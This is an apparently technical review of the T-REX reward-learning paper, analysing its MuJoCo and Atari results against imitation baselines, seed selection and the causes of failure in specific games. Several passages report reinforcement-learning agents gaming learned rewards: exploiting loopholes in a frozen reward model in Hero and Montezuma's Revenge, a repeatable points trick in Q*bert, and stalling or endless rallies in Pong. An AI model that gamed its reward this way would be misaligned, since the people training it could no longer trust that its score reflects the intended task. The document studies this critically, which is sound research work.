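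Dividing by the best demonstration also makes results look better at the stages with the worst demonstrations. HalfCheetah's stage 1 has one of the highest ratios in the table, yet the policy covered only 24 per cent of the distance PPO covered with the true reward. At stage 3 the ratio is less than half as large, but the policy covered 72 per cent of that distance. T-REX came close to matching PPO only on Hopper. At stage 1 it did so with nine demonstrations, the best of which travelled less than a quarter as far as PPO.

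Better demonstrations didn't always produce a better policy. Hopper's stage 2 contains all nine trajectories from stage 1 and three better ones, but T-REX's distance fell from 15.13 to 10.10. That drop is rather large to attribute to luck in PPO training. The reward networks may have come out worse the second time. The 25 trials can't show whether this happened because, as Brown and colleagues describe them, they repeat only the policy training and rollouts, not the reward training or the collection of demonstrations. The standard deviations therefore probably understate how much the results would vary if the whole method were repeated.

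### HalfCheetah: the same crawl, but faster

Brown and colleagues also compared how the HalfCheetah policies moved. The PPO learner that supplied the demonstrations crawled at first and only later tried to move upright. The best stage 1 demonstration shows a crawl, and the T-REX policy trained from that stage crawled in much the same style but faster. At stage 2 the policy again resembled the best demonstration, but its gait was faster and somewhat steadier. Brown and colleagues called the stage 3 gait near-optimal, although the policy still covered 28 per cent less distance than PPO.

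The stage 1 policy crawled, possibly because the reward networks had learned to reward some features of a good crawl as well as its speed. If the learned reward had depended on forward speed alone, PPO should have been able to find the upright gait, as it did with the true reward. Alternatively, PPO may have settled into crawling early and never learned another gait, which can happen even with a perfect reward. In either case, the policy went beyond the demonstrations much more in speed than in gait.

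HalfCheetah is the clearest of the three tests because every episode has the same length. According to *imitation* (2022), a paper on a software library for imitation learning, HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, whereas the standard versions of Hopper and Ant do so when the body reaches an unhealthy state, such as a fall. The unknown constant in a T-REX reward therefore adds the same total to every HalfCheetah episode and makes no difference there.

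T-REX's advantage over imitation learning was most consistent on HalfCheetah. BCO reached between 52 and 64 per cent of the best demonstration's distance, and GAIL between 19 and 59 per cent. T-REX's policy travelled at least five times as far as GAIL's at every stage. Part of that gap may be because Brown and colleagues trained GAIL on all the demonstrations in a stage, including the worst.

### Hopper: GAIL beat the demonstrations too

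Brown and colleagues wrote that BCO and GAIL "usually fail to perform better than the average demonstration" because they imitate the demonstrator. This fits the HalfCheetah results but not GAIL's results on Hopper, where it travelled 2.19, 2.04 and 1.59 times as far as the best demonstration at the three stages. At stage 2 GAIL also travelled farther than T-REX (10.99 against 10.10), though the difference is smaller than either standard deviation.

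The D-REX experiments showed the same pattern, measured by true return instead of distance. On Hopper, Brown and colleagues measured 2,700.2 for GAIL, 2,072.0 for D-REX and 1,167.9 for the best demonstration. On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 85.2, D-REX 972.9 and the best demonstration 187.7. The D-REX and GAIL figures are each the best of three training runs. The experiments did not include Ant.

GAIL never received a ranking, so something else must have carried it past the Hopper demonstrations. One candidate is a side effect of its reward formula. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined the common version

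$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1. This reward is always positive. When a fall ends the episode, every extra step on its feet earns the policy something, however badly the discriminator judges its movements. To isolate the effect, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations or reward learning, the resulting Hopper policy earned a return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's.

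The bias depends on the implementation. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested three implementations of GAIL on a tiny task in which the policy can either keep moving between two states or leave and end the episode. Staying is best in one version of the task, where each step gives a reward of +1, and leaving is best in the other, where each step gives −1. Two implementations matched the expert when staying was best and did worse than random play when leaving was best. The third had the opposite bias. They warned that such a bias makes scores "spuriously high" on tasks where it matches the goal.

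Hopper is such a task, since a body that falls stops covering ground. But a survival bonus alone can't explain the GAIL result. Gym's Hopper reward includes one point for each step the body stays healthy, so balancing on the spot for a full 1,000-step episode would earn about the return that Kostrikov and colleagues measured. It would cover no distance, though, and GAIL covered between 8 and 13 units. A more plausible explanation is that GAIL copied a forward hop from the demonstrations and, with an added incentive not to fall, kept hopping for longer than the demonstrators. The T-REX paper doesn't test this, and Brown and colleagues did not specify which GAIL implementation they used on MuJoCo. For D-REX they used the OpenAI Baselines default.

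T-REX could have benefited from a similar accident. The level of its learned reward is arbitrary, and remains so after dividing by the standard deviation. A positive level would have given the Hopper policy a survival bonus, while a negative one could have made each extra step reduce the policy's total reward, which would favour an early fall. A Hopper run with a fixed reward per step and the same control penalty would have measured this effect. Brown and colleagues later ran a fixed-reward comparison for D-REX, but only on Atari.

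For Hopper, T-REX's lead over GAIL is better evidence for the value of the ranking than its lead over the demonstrations. T-REX's policy travelled 7.04 units farther than GAIL's at stage 1 and 3.17 farther at stage 3, but slightly less far at stage 2. This comparison doesn't isolate the ranking's effect, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

### What the control penalty contributed

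In the MuJoCo experiments, Brown and colleagues added Gym's hand-written control penalty to the reward T-REX learned. They called the penalty a "standard safety prior" for robotics, meaning a preference for small joint torques that an engineer would want in almost any task. It is also a term in the true reward, so they gave the policy a small part of what T-REX was supposed to infer.

To check whether the penalty could explain the results, they trained a policy on it alone. That policy did not move forward, as one would expect, since it could avoid the penalty most easily by applying no torque. The T-REX policies' forward movement must therefore have come from the learned reward.

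The check doesn't show how much the penalty helped when combined with the learned reward, and Brown and colleagues reported no run on the learned reward alone. The networks had seen only poor demonstrations, and they could easily have given high rewards to violent movements unlike anything in their training data. A penalty on large torques would discourage some of those movements. But if the penalty were too large relative to the learned reward, it could do harm by making standing still attractive. This balance depends on the division by the standard deviation and on the weight $c$, not on the ranking.

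### The Ant failure

In Ant's stage 1 demonstrations, the agent hardly moved. T-REX travelled 4.93 units, which is three times the best demonstration's distance but less than 3 per cent of the 182.23 units that PPO reached with the true reward. At stage 2 the learner had 28 more demonstrations, including one from a policy that travelled 54.64 units on average, but T-REX's distance rose only to 7.34 units.

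PPO learned to make Ant walk when trained on the true reward, so the likely cause of T-REX's failure at stage 2 is the learned reward, perhaps in combination with the control penalty. Brown and colleagues attributed the failure to the learned returns being less correlated with the true returns on Ant than on the other two bodies. Their evidence is indirect, because the plot they referred to shows the reward learned from stage 1, where T-REX beat the best demonstration, rather than from stage 2.

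The failure also shows a risk of discarding the demonstrations before policy training. If the learned reward is wrong, nothing prevents the policy from performing worse than the demonstrations. On Ant's stage 2, BCO, which copies behaviour directly, travelled 26.56 units, just under half the best demonstration's distance but 3.6 times T-REX's. GAIL had all forty demonstrations and their actions but travelled only 5.84 units.

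The significance of BCO's win depends on its training data, which the T-REX paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, BCO trained on only the best demonstration in each stage on MuJoCo. According to the appendix, it received the full set, and restricting it to the best few did not help. That appendix passage also describes networks that take screen images as input, so it may apply only to Atari, although this isn't stated. If the main text is right, BCO had one good example of walking to copy, and choosing it required knowing which demonstration ranked first. If BCO trained on all forty, it reached nearly half the best distance even though many of the demonstrations were much worse, and T-REX's 7.34 would look even weaker by comparison.

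## Did they beat the best demonstration in Atari games?

In the 2019 Atari tests, the policy trained on the learned reward outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight games, by anything from 25 per cent in Seaquest to a factor of 40 in Q\*bert. It scored no points in the eighth game, Hero. But the demonstrations were poor because they came from a program early in its training. In several of these games, a policy trained on a reward that contained no information about the demonstrations also beat them.

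### Twelve games by a beginner

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO policy on the true score, saved a copy every 50 training updates, and recorded twelve full games from the saved copies. They changed the schedule for two games. PPO improved so quickly at Seaquest that they used a copy from every fifth update. In Enduro, PPO scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so they began at update 3,100.

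For the later D-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues counted 51,200 simulation steps for every 50 updates. At that rate, the most experienced demonstrator had trained for about 600,000 steps, if the twelve games came from the first twelve copies. Schulman and colleagues trained their Atari policies for 10 million steps.

The reward network takes screen images as input, and most Atari screens display the score. A network could satisfy the ranking by reading the digits, so Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives in every game. They also masked other displays that give away progress:

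- the sector number and the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider
- the car's race position in Enduro
- the diver count and oxygen meter in Seaquest
- the power level and inventory in Hero

Masking made the test more demanding, though deciding what to mask took some knowledge of each game.

The network is small, with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each, a layer of 64 units, and a single output. With 84-by-84-pixel images and no padding, it has about 65,000 weights. For seven of the games, it trained for 30,000 steps on 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. In Enduro, rewards learned from short snippets produced policies that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

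Brown and colleagues then used PPO to train a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames. They did this with three random seeds, played 30 games with each policy, and reported the highest of the three average scores.

### The scores

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | T-REX ÷ best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686.0 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 2.50 |
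| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 | 6.92 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 | 6.99 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | not meaningful |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 40.43 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 1.72 |

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so a ratio of scores would be meaningless. The T-REX policy lost by an average of two points, whereas the best demonstration lost by six. The policy therefore beat the best demonstration but didn't master the game, since it still lost on average.

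T-REX also outscored both BCO and GAIL in every game except Hero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither method imitated the demonstrations successfully. BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight games, and GAIL exceeded it only in Space Invaders. In *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested a policy that presses buttons at random, and it scored 162 in Q\*bert and 156 in Space Invaders. BCO did no better, scoring 150 and 88.

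BCO inferred the demonstrator's actions using a model trained on 20,000 steps of random play. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which receives the actions, did much better in the D-REX experiments. Brown and colleagues trained it on ten demonstrations per game, and it reached at least 79 per cent of the demonstrations' average score in all seven games they tried. A competent imitator should therefore score close to the average demonstration. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, so it would probably have beaten a competent imitator in those games too.

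### The best of three training runs

The highest of three results is usually better than a typical result. If the averages from different seeds follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the best of three is

$$\mu+\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma\approx\mu+0.85\,\sigma.$$

Brown and colleagues didn't report the other two averages or any standard deviation for Atari, so $\sigma$ is unknown. It wouldn't have to be very large to matter in Seaquest. If $\sigma$ were 174, a method that averaged 600 points, the same as the best demonstration, would be expected to score 747 on its best seed.

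Selecting the best of three runs also affects the count of wins. If, in every game, each training run had only an even chance of beating the best demonstration, the best of three would beat it with probability $1-(1/2)^3=0.875$. The expected count would then be seven wins in eight games, the same number that Brown and colleagues reported.

The leads in three games are too large to be explained by reporting only the best of three seeds. None of these games except Pong gives negative scores, so in the others the mean of the three seeds must be at least a third of the best seed's score. Even if the other two seeds had scored zero, the means would have been 73.8 in Breakout, 195.6 in Enduro and 10,781.9 in Q\*bert, all well above the best demonstration. In Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the mean would have fallen below the best demonstration in that worst case.

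Brown and colleagues said they reported the best seed in the D-REX experiments because PPO training is variable. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent trained on the learned reward can play well at all. But picking the best seed requires the true score, which someone using T-REX on a real task would not have.

The comparison was also harder for T-REX to win because T-REX's score is an average over 30 games, while the best demonstration is the highest-scoring of twelve games. The demonstration's score may therefore partly reflect luck.

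### How high was the bar?

A weak demonstrator is easier to beat than a strong one because it leaves more room for improvement, and even a rough reward may be good enough. If a policy trained on a rough reward reached a quarter of the score that PPO gets from the true one, then by Schulman and colleagues' figures for PPO, it would more than double the best demonstration's score in Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert. It would still fall short of the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

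As a check on D-REX, Brown and colleagues trained PPO with a reward of +1 at every time step, regardless of what was happening on the screen. This constant reward does not depend on demonstrations, so its scores can also serve as a baseline for T-REX. The table below compares them with the scores of T-REX and of PPO trained on the true score. The constant-reward and true-score results are not available for Hero.

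| Game | Best demonstration | Constant reward | T-REX | PPO on true score | Best demonstration ÷ PPO | T-REX ÷ PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,583.5 | 3,335.7 | 1,590.0 | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| Breakout | 32 | 68.9 | 221.3 | 274.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 586.8 | 758.3 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Pong | −6 | −5.3 | −2.0 | 20.7 | – | – |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 17,073.8 | 32,345.8 | 14,293.3 | 0.06 | 2.26 |
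| Seaquest | 600 | 1 | 747.3 | 1,204.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 624 | 1,032.5 | 942.5 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

Agents trained on the constant reward beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games, although only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. The constant reward works because a player who stays alive longer usually has more time to score. So in those five games, beating the best demonstration doesn't prove that T-REX learned anything from the ranking.

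Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because a policy can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing. Policies trained on the constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. T-REX scored 586.8 and 747.3, so its learned reward must have been more useful than a bonus for survival. T-REX also scored more than three times as much as the constant reward in Breakout, and it scored higher in every other game except Beam Rider, where it scored 40 per cent less.

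T-REX looks less impressive when compared with PPO on the true score than with the best demonstration. In Breakout and Enduro, it improved sevenfold on the best demonstration but still scored about a fifth below PPO. In Pong, it scored almost 23 points lower than PPO, which won nearly every point.

T-REX scored higher than PPO in Beam Rider, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. A more accurate reward can't explain this, because PPO was trained on the true score. The gap may partly reflect how the PPO figures were reported, since Schulman and colleagues gave means over three seeds, not the best of three. PPO's 1,590 in Beam Rider is also far below what a program can get by training on the true score, as the same researchers measured 3,863.3 with another algorithm, ACER. In Q\*bert, the T-REX policy found a trick it could repeat for points.

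The T-REX policies may also have trained for much longer than the PPO policies in the table. Schulman and colleagues trained the PPO policies for 40 million frames, or 10 million time steps at four frames per step. In *T-REX-IRL*, a public reimplementation, AdrianAbeyta describes a run of 50 million frames "as in the paper" but sets the program to 50 million time steps. If Brown and colleagues used the same setting, their policies trained five times as long as the PPO policies, rather than only a quarter longer.

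### Demonstrations by human novices

A partly trained program may play badly in different ways from a person, so Brown and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of human play. The recordings came from a dataset that Kurin and colleagues had collected from people playing Atari games in a web browser. It contains 2,367 recordings of five games, about 45 hours of play by people of widely varying skill. Brown and colleagues removed recordings with duplicate scores and selected twelve per game. They again ranked the recordings by true score instead of asking people to rank them.

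| Game | Best of the twelve | Average of the twelve | T-REX | T-REX ÷ best | Random play | Best in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 27,900 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 | 0.40 | 211 | 29,311 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 | 7.85 | 162 | 41,425 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 | 2.32 | 156 | 3,355 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 | 4.75 | 30,368 | 67,150 |

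T-REX beat the best of its twelve human demonstrations in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored below it in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues accurately described the demonstrations as novice play, since even the best scored between 2 and 14 per cent of the highest score in the full dataset. T-REX didn't come near that score in any of the five games.

T-REX's win in Video Pinball means very little. Random play scored 30,368 in Kurin and colleagues' test, about 1.5 times T-REX's score of roughly 20,000 and seven times the best demonstration's score. Their emulator settings may have differed from Brown and colleagues', so the scores are not exactly comparable, but T-REX's score does not clearly show that it learned to play.

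In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 6,869.2, which is 42 times as much as random play but well below the 17,073.8 that PPO got from the constant reward. Space Invaders is the most convincing of the three wins, because T-REX scored seven times as much as random play and 75 per cent more than PPO did with the constant reward. T-REX also scored slightly higher there with human demonstrations than with the program's (1,092.0 against 1,032.5), even though the best human game was worse than the program's best.

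Kurin and colleagues had trained an imitator on the same dataset, using either all the recordings or only the higher-scoring ones. It had access to the game rewards and to recordings of far better players than T-REX learned from, yet its best scores were 545 in Q\*bert and 144 in Space Invaders. Much of T-REX's advantage probably came from its policy practising the game for 50 million frames, whereas the imitator learned only from recordings.

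### Sixty-six comparisons against thousands

Brown and colleagues also compared their results with those in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where Ibarz and colleagues had combined expert demonstrations with comparisons made during training. Seven games appear in both sets of experiments:

| Game | Best demonstration, Ibarz and colleagues | Score, Ibarz and colleagues | Best demonstration, T-REX | Score, T-REX |
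|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 1,188 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 33 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 600 | 747.3 |

Two of the T-REX demonstrations have different scores here from those in Brown and colleagues' main results: 1,188 instead of 1,332 in Beam Rider, and 33 instead of 32 in Breakout. Brown and colleagues did not explain the differences, which are too small to change the result in either game.

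Brown and colleagues contrasted T-REX's maximum of 66 comparisons with 3,400 labels for the earlier method. The true gap was larger, because Ibarz and colleagues took the earlier method's scores from runs on their full schedule, which used 6,800 labels plus labels that the program generated automatically from the demonstrations.

Counting labels exaggerates the saving in human effort, however, because each T-REX comparison is between two complete games, which take longer to watch than the 1.7-second clips Ibarz and colleagues used. They estimated that a person could label 750 pairs of clips an hour, or 6,800 in about nine hours. Someone who watched each of the twelve games once could still probably put them in order in far less time. In both sets of experiments, a computer generated the labels behind these scores from the true score, so neither measured the human time directly.

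On Atari, T-REX's only supervision was one ranking of twelve demonstrations, fixed before the policy began to train. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a newer imitation method, implies instead that T-REX needs "large amounts of supervision or expert ranking feedback during training".

T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and Ibarz and colleagues' program scored higher in the other four games. These scores are not strictly comparable. The T-REX figures are the best of three seeds, whereas Ibarz and colleagues averaged three runs. Their program also trained for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames. Its Seaquest score was low because they had removed the signals that mark the end of a game and the program never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, a problem unrelated to the number of labels. The same kind of program reached 12,400 in Seaquest with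 the true score as its reward.

The most important difference is in the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues reported that Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations were 38 times better on average, but did not explain how they calculated this. The ratios in the table range from 2.4 in Breakout to 169 in Seaquest. Without Pong, the mean ratio is about 55 and the median about 13, so Q\*bert and Seaquest account for most of the mean.

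Ibarz and colleagues' earlier method beat its own best demonstration much less often than T-REX did, but the result reverses when each method is compared with the other's demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' scores exceed T-REX's best demonstration in six of the seven shared games, all but Seaquest, while T-REX's scores exceed their best demonstration only in Breakout. T-REX might have learned a better reward from their expert demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with them. Even a perfect reward might not have been enough to beat those demonstrations. When Schulman and colleagues trained PPO on the true score, it beat them in only two of the eight games with figures for both, Breakout and Pong.

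## Which games failed, and why?

T-REX failed outright in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. It beat the best demonstration in Pong, but more by avoiding defeat than by winning. It worked in Enduro only after a change to the training data, and it improved only slightly in Seaquest. The learned reward is the most likely cause of the poor results in Hero, Ms Pacman and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO would probably have failed even with the true score.

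### A wrong reward or a failed search?

A policy can score badly because the learned reward is wrong, or because reinforcement learning never finds the behaviour that would earn a high learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues drew this distinction for their own Atari experiments. For T-REX, the most direct way to distinguish the two causes would be to compare the learned return $\hat J$ of the final policy $\hat\pi$ with that of the best demonstration $\tau^*$, using the same rewards that PPO received.

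If $\hat J(\hat\pi)>\hat J(\tau^*)$ but the policy's true score is lower than that of $\tau^*$, PPO optimized the learned reward successfully and the reward is wrong. If $\hat J(\hat\pi)<\hat J(\tau^*)$, PPO missed behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward, although the reward might also be wrong. Brown and colleagues did not report this comparison for any of the failed games.

PPO runs on the true score provide indirect evidence. The table first shows the range of scores across three sources. Schulman and colleagues left out Hero, but *SLM Lab* (2019), a benchmark of reinforcement learning software, includes it, and *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) is the third source. The table then shows results from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which reports longer runs of 200 million steps.

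| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | PPO on true score, shorter runs | PPO on true score, 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 17,412 | 31,967 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 | 9 to 42 | 2,368 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 550.7 | 2,097 to 2,104 | 7,041 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 19.0 to 20.7 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 1,205 to 1,715 | 1,927 |

With the true score, PPO beats the best demonstration in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

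### Hero: worse than random play

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, destroying enemies and rescuing people. The T-REX policy averaged 0 points in the best of three training runs. Hero has no negative scores, so all 90 test games ended without a point.

*SLM Lab* reports a score of 706 for random play, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports 1,027, both higher than T-REX's score of 0. A policy that had learned nothing should score about the same as random play, so the 0 suggests that training on the learned reward drove the policy away from actions that earn points.

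PPO's exploration is unlikely to be the main problem, because a PPO policy trained on the true score played the 13,235-point game early in its training, and the T-REX policy trained for at least 20 times as long. PPO's results on Hero vary between implementations. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it averaged only 1,741 after 10 million frames, but the T-REX policy trained for 50 million.

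Brown and colleagues attributed the failures to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. They had observed the poor extrapolation, since the learned returns correlated only weakly with the true ones, but they were conjecturing that complexity played a role.

The Hero frame with the lowest learned reward showed the player setting off a bomb that killed the character and left the wall standing. A low reward is reasonable there, but a policy could avoid such frames by staying away from all bombs and enemies, and would then score very little. One frame can't establish that the trained policy did this.

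A frozen reward had already failed in Hero, even though it was learned from thousands of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues took a reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its game score collapsed. When they kept updating the reward model during training, their agent scored 35,000. Their reinforcement learning algorithm differed from the one used with T-REX, so the experiment is not a direct test of T-REX.

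The policy may also have done nothing. In the D-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues found that agents sometimes sat at the start screen, collecting a small positive reward at every step. They fixed this by adding four recordings of inactivity per game as the lowest-ranked demonstrations. They described no such recordings for T-REX, and they left Hero out of the D-REX tests. Watching the failed policy play would show whether it was idle or avoiding danger.

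### Montezuma's Revenge: too few points to learn from

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and other items while avoiding enemies and traps. Points are so rare that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). This explains PPO's scores of 9 and 42. Even with a perfect copy of the true score as its reward, T-REX would probably not have beaten the best novice, who scored 2,600.

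The learned reward may still have been at fault. T-REX gives every frame a reward, so a good learned reward could rise as the player approached a key, which would make it much easier to follow than the score. Ibarz and colleagues reached 3,000 points with a learned reward, but they gave their agent expert demonstrations to imitate and kept updating the reward. The agent made no progress without the demonstrations, and it exploited loopholes in the reward when the reward was frozen, as it did in Hero.

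The 2018 paper avoids the exploration problem by starting each episode from a state chosen from a demonstration. Doing the same with T-REX, by starting the policy a few moves from a key, could separate the two causes. If the policy still ignored the key, the learned reward would be wrong. If it collected the key only from nearby starts, exploration would be the main obstacle.

### Ms Pacman: a reachable score

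Poor exploration is a less convincing explanation for the failure in Ms Pacman. PPO trained on the true score reaches about 2,100, 50% more than the best novice game, while T-REX scored 550.7, less than the average novice. The learned reward is therefore the most likely cause, although Brown and colleagues did not publish learned returns for the games with human demonstrations.

The T-REX paper points out that Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze while balancing objectives such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. In Ms Pacman, a ghost is normally deadly, but for a few seconds after the player eats a power pellet, eating a ghost earns far more points than eating an ordinary pellet. The reward network must learn from twelve playthroughs when to reward being near a ghost and when to penalise it.

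A ranking doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another. This could also matter in Ms Pacman, where playing well requires judging whether chasing a ghost is worth the risk, but nobody has tested whether it caused T-REX to fail there.

### Pong: learning not to lose

In Pong, the T-REX policy lost by an average of two points, whereas PPO trained on the true score wins by about 20. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured longer games without a clear winner.

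All twelve demonstrations were defeats, so the ranking could show only how to lose by less. Keeping the ball in play is one way to do that. A reward for long rallies would therefore fit the ranking well, but it would not teach the policy to score.

Christiano and colleagues saw much the same behaviour two years earlier. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Their full method nearly matched the results of training on the true score.

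The lack of winning demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because D-REX also failed in Pong with better demonstrations. Its demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average and by 14 in its best game, but the D-REX policy lost by 9.5. Brown and colleagues found that the D-REX reward was lowest just after the opponent scored, so the network apparently learned to penalize conceding points, which alone is not enough to win. Positive rewards at every step may add to the problem, since winning the final point ends the game and stops the rewards.

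### Enduro: why short snippets scored nothing

Enduro is an endurance race in which the driver must overtake a set number of cars each day to stay in the race, as *LESSON* (2023) describes it. After short snippets had produced a policy that scored no points, Brown and colleagues replaced them with nearly complete games, prepared as follows:

1. Pick two full demonstrations at random.
2. Remove between zero and five frames from the start of each.
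3. Choose a number from 3 to 6 and keep only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame accordingly.
4. Label the pair by the ranking of the two games.

They repeated this to make 2,000 pairs and trained the network for 10,000 steps, a third of the usual number. Skipping observations loses little information because each one contains four consecutive screen images, so keeping every fourth observation would still cover every image once. The final policy scored seven times as much as the best demonstration.

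Brown and colleagues did not explain why Enduro needed whole games, but one likely reason is that cutting demonstrations into snippets makes the labels noisy. A Breakout snippet shows how many bricks the player has already broken, whereas an Enduro snippet shows a car on a road without its race position. A good driver's snippet may contain a crash and a poor driver's may contain an overtake, but these events average out over a whole race.

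The start-time rule could have added to the problem, because it favours later frames and Enduro's scenery changes as the day passes. A network could match many of the labels by giving higher rewards to frames with later lighting, whether or not the car was overtaking anyone. This shortcut would not work for ranking whole games that cover the same part of the day, because they contain the same lighting.

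Short clips can work in Enduro under other conditions. Ibarz and colleagues used clips of 25 steps, but they labelled each pair by the points scored in the clips themselves. Their reward model often failed to separate clips that differed by a single point, yet it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent scored 1,200. Brown and colleagues returned to short clips for D-REX, and its policy scored 247.9, compared with 134 for the best demonstration. The D-REX training set had 40,000 pairs and included games played entirely at random, which should be easy to tell from competent driving even in a short clip. The problem in T-REX was therefore probably the combination of short clips, labels taken from whole games and demonstrations that looked much alike.

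### Seaquest: a small gain with a good reward

The gain in Seaquest is small enough that reporting the best of three runs may explain part of it, but the learned reward seems to have been reasonable. Brown and colleagues reported that it extrapolated accurately, and the frame with the lowest learned reward showed an enemy about to hit the player's submarine.

PPO does poorly in Seaquest even when trained on the true score, reaching only 1,927 after 200 million steps, compared with 42,055 for a human player. The submarine must surface regularly for air, and *MinAtar* (2019), which introduced simplified versions of several Atari games, notes that learning to do so takes significant exploration. T-REX had a further handicap because Brown and colleagues hid the oxygen meter from its reward network.

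The D-REX policy's results suggest a possible cause. It averaged 801.0 points with a standard deviation of only 4.4, and its lowest score was 800. Such uniform scores would make sense if the submarine shot enemies until its air ran out and never surfaced, although Brown and colleagues did not report whether it did. If T-REX's policy had the same problem, a better reward for shooting would not have raised its score much.

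### Does anything separate the failures from the successes?

The table includes the successful games for comparison. "Match" means how well the learned returns tracked the true ones.

| Game | Outcome | Match | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | No points | Weak | Wrong reward, possibly exploited |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No points | Not reported | Exploration, perhaps also the reward |
| Ms Pacman | Below the average demonstration | Not reported | Probably the reward |
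| Pong | Beat the best demonstration but still lost | Weak | Reward for long rallies |
| Seaquest | Small gain | Good | PPO's difficulty in learning to surface |
| Enduro | No points with snippets, large gain with whole games | Good with whole games | Misleading snippet labels |
| Q\*bert | Large gain | Weak | A repeatable trick for points |
| Beam Rider, Breakout, Space Invaders | Beat the best demonstration | Good | Reward extrapolated well |

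No single feature completely separates the games where T-REX failed from those where it succeeded. T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five games where its learned reward closely matched the game score, but where the match was weak, results ranged from no points in Hero to a huge score in Q\*bert. Someone using T-REX on a task without a score also could not measure this match.

Exploration difficulty can be judged beforehand. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) classes a game as hard if small random departures from the current policy are not enough to find high-scoring play. Its hard games include Montezuma's Revenge, Ms Pacman and Q\*bert, and *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024) puts Hero in the same class. All three outright failures are therefore hard-exploration games, but so is Q\*bert,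 where T-REX succeeded. PPO trained on the true score can also beat the best demonstration in Hero and Ms Pacman, so exploration difficulty alone doesn't explain those two failures.

Brown and colleagues' explanation, mazes combined with competing objectives, fits all three failures and excludes Q\*bert, which has no maze. Competing objectives alone don't explain the failures, since Seaquest, which was not among them, also requires the player to collect divers, shoot enemies and come up for air. Three games are too few to tell whether mazes are the obstacle, especially since T-REX learned from human demonstrations on two of them but not on the third.

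## What was the learned reward responding to?

In five of the eight Atari games, the learned return rose with the game score, even for play much better than any demonstration. This correlation could have come partly from rewarding survival, since better Atari players tend to survive longer. Later experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that the learned rewards reflected both skill and survival, in proportions that varied between games.

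### What the extrapolation plots show

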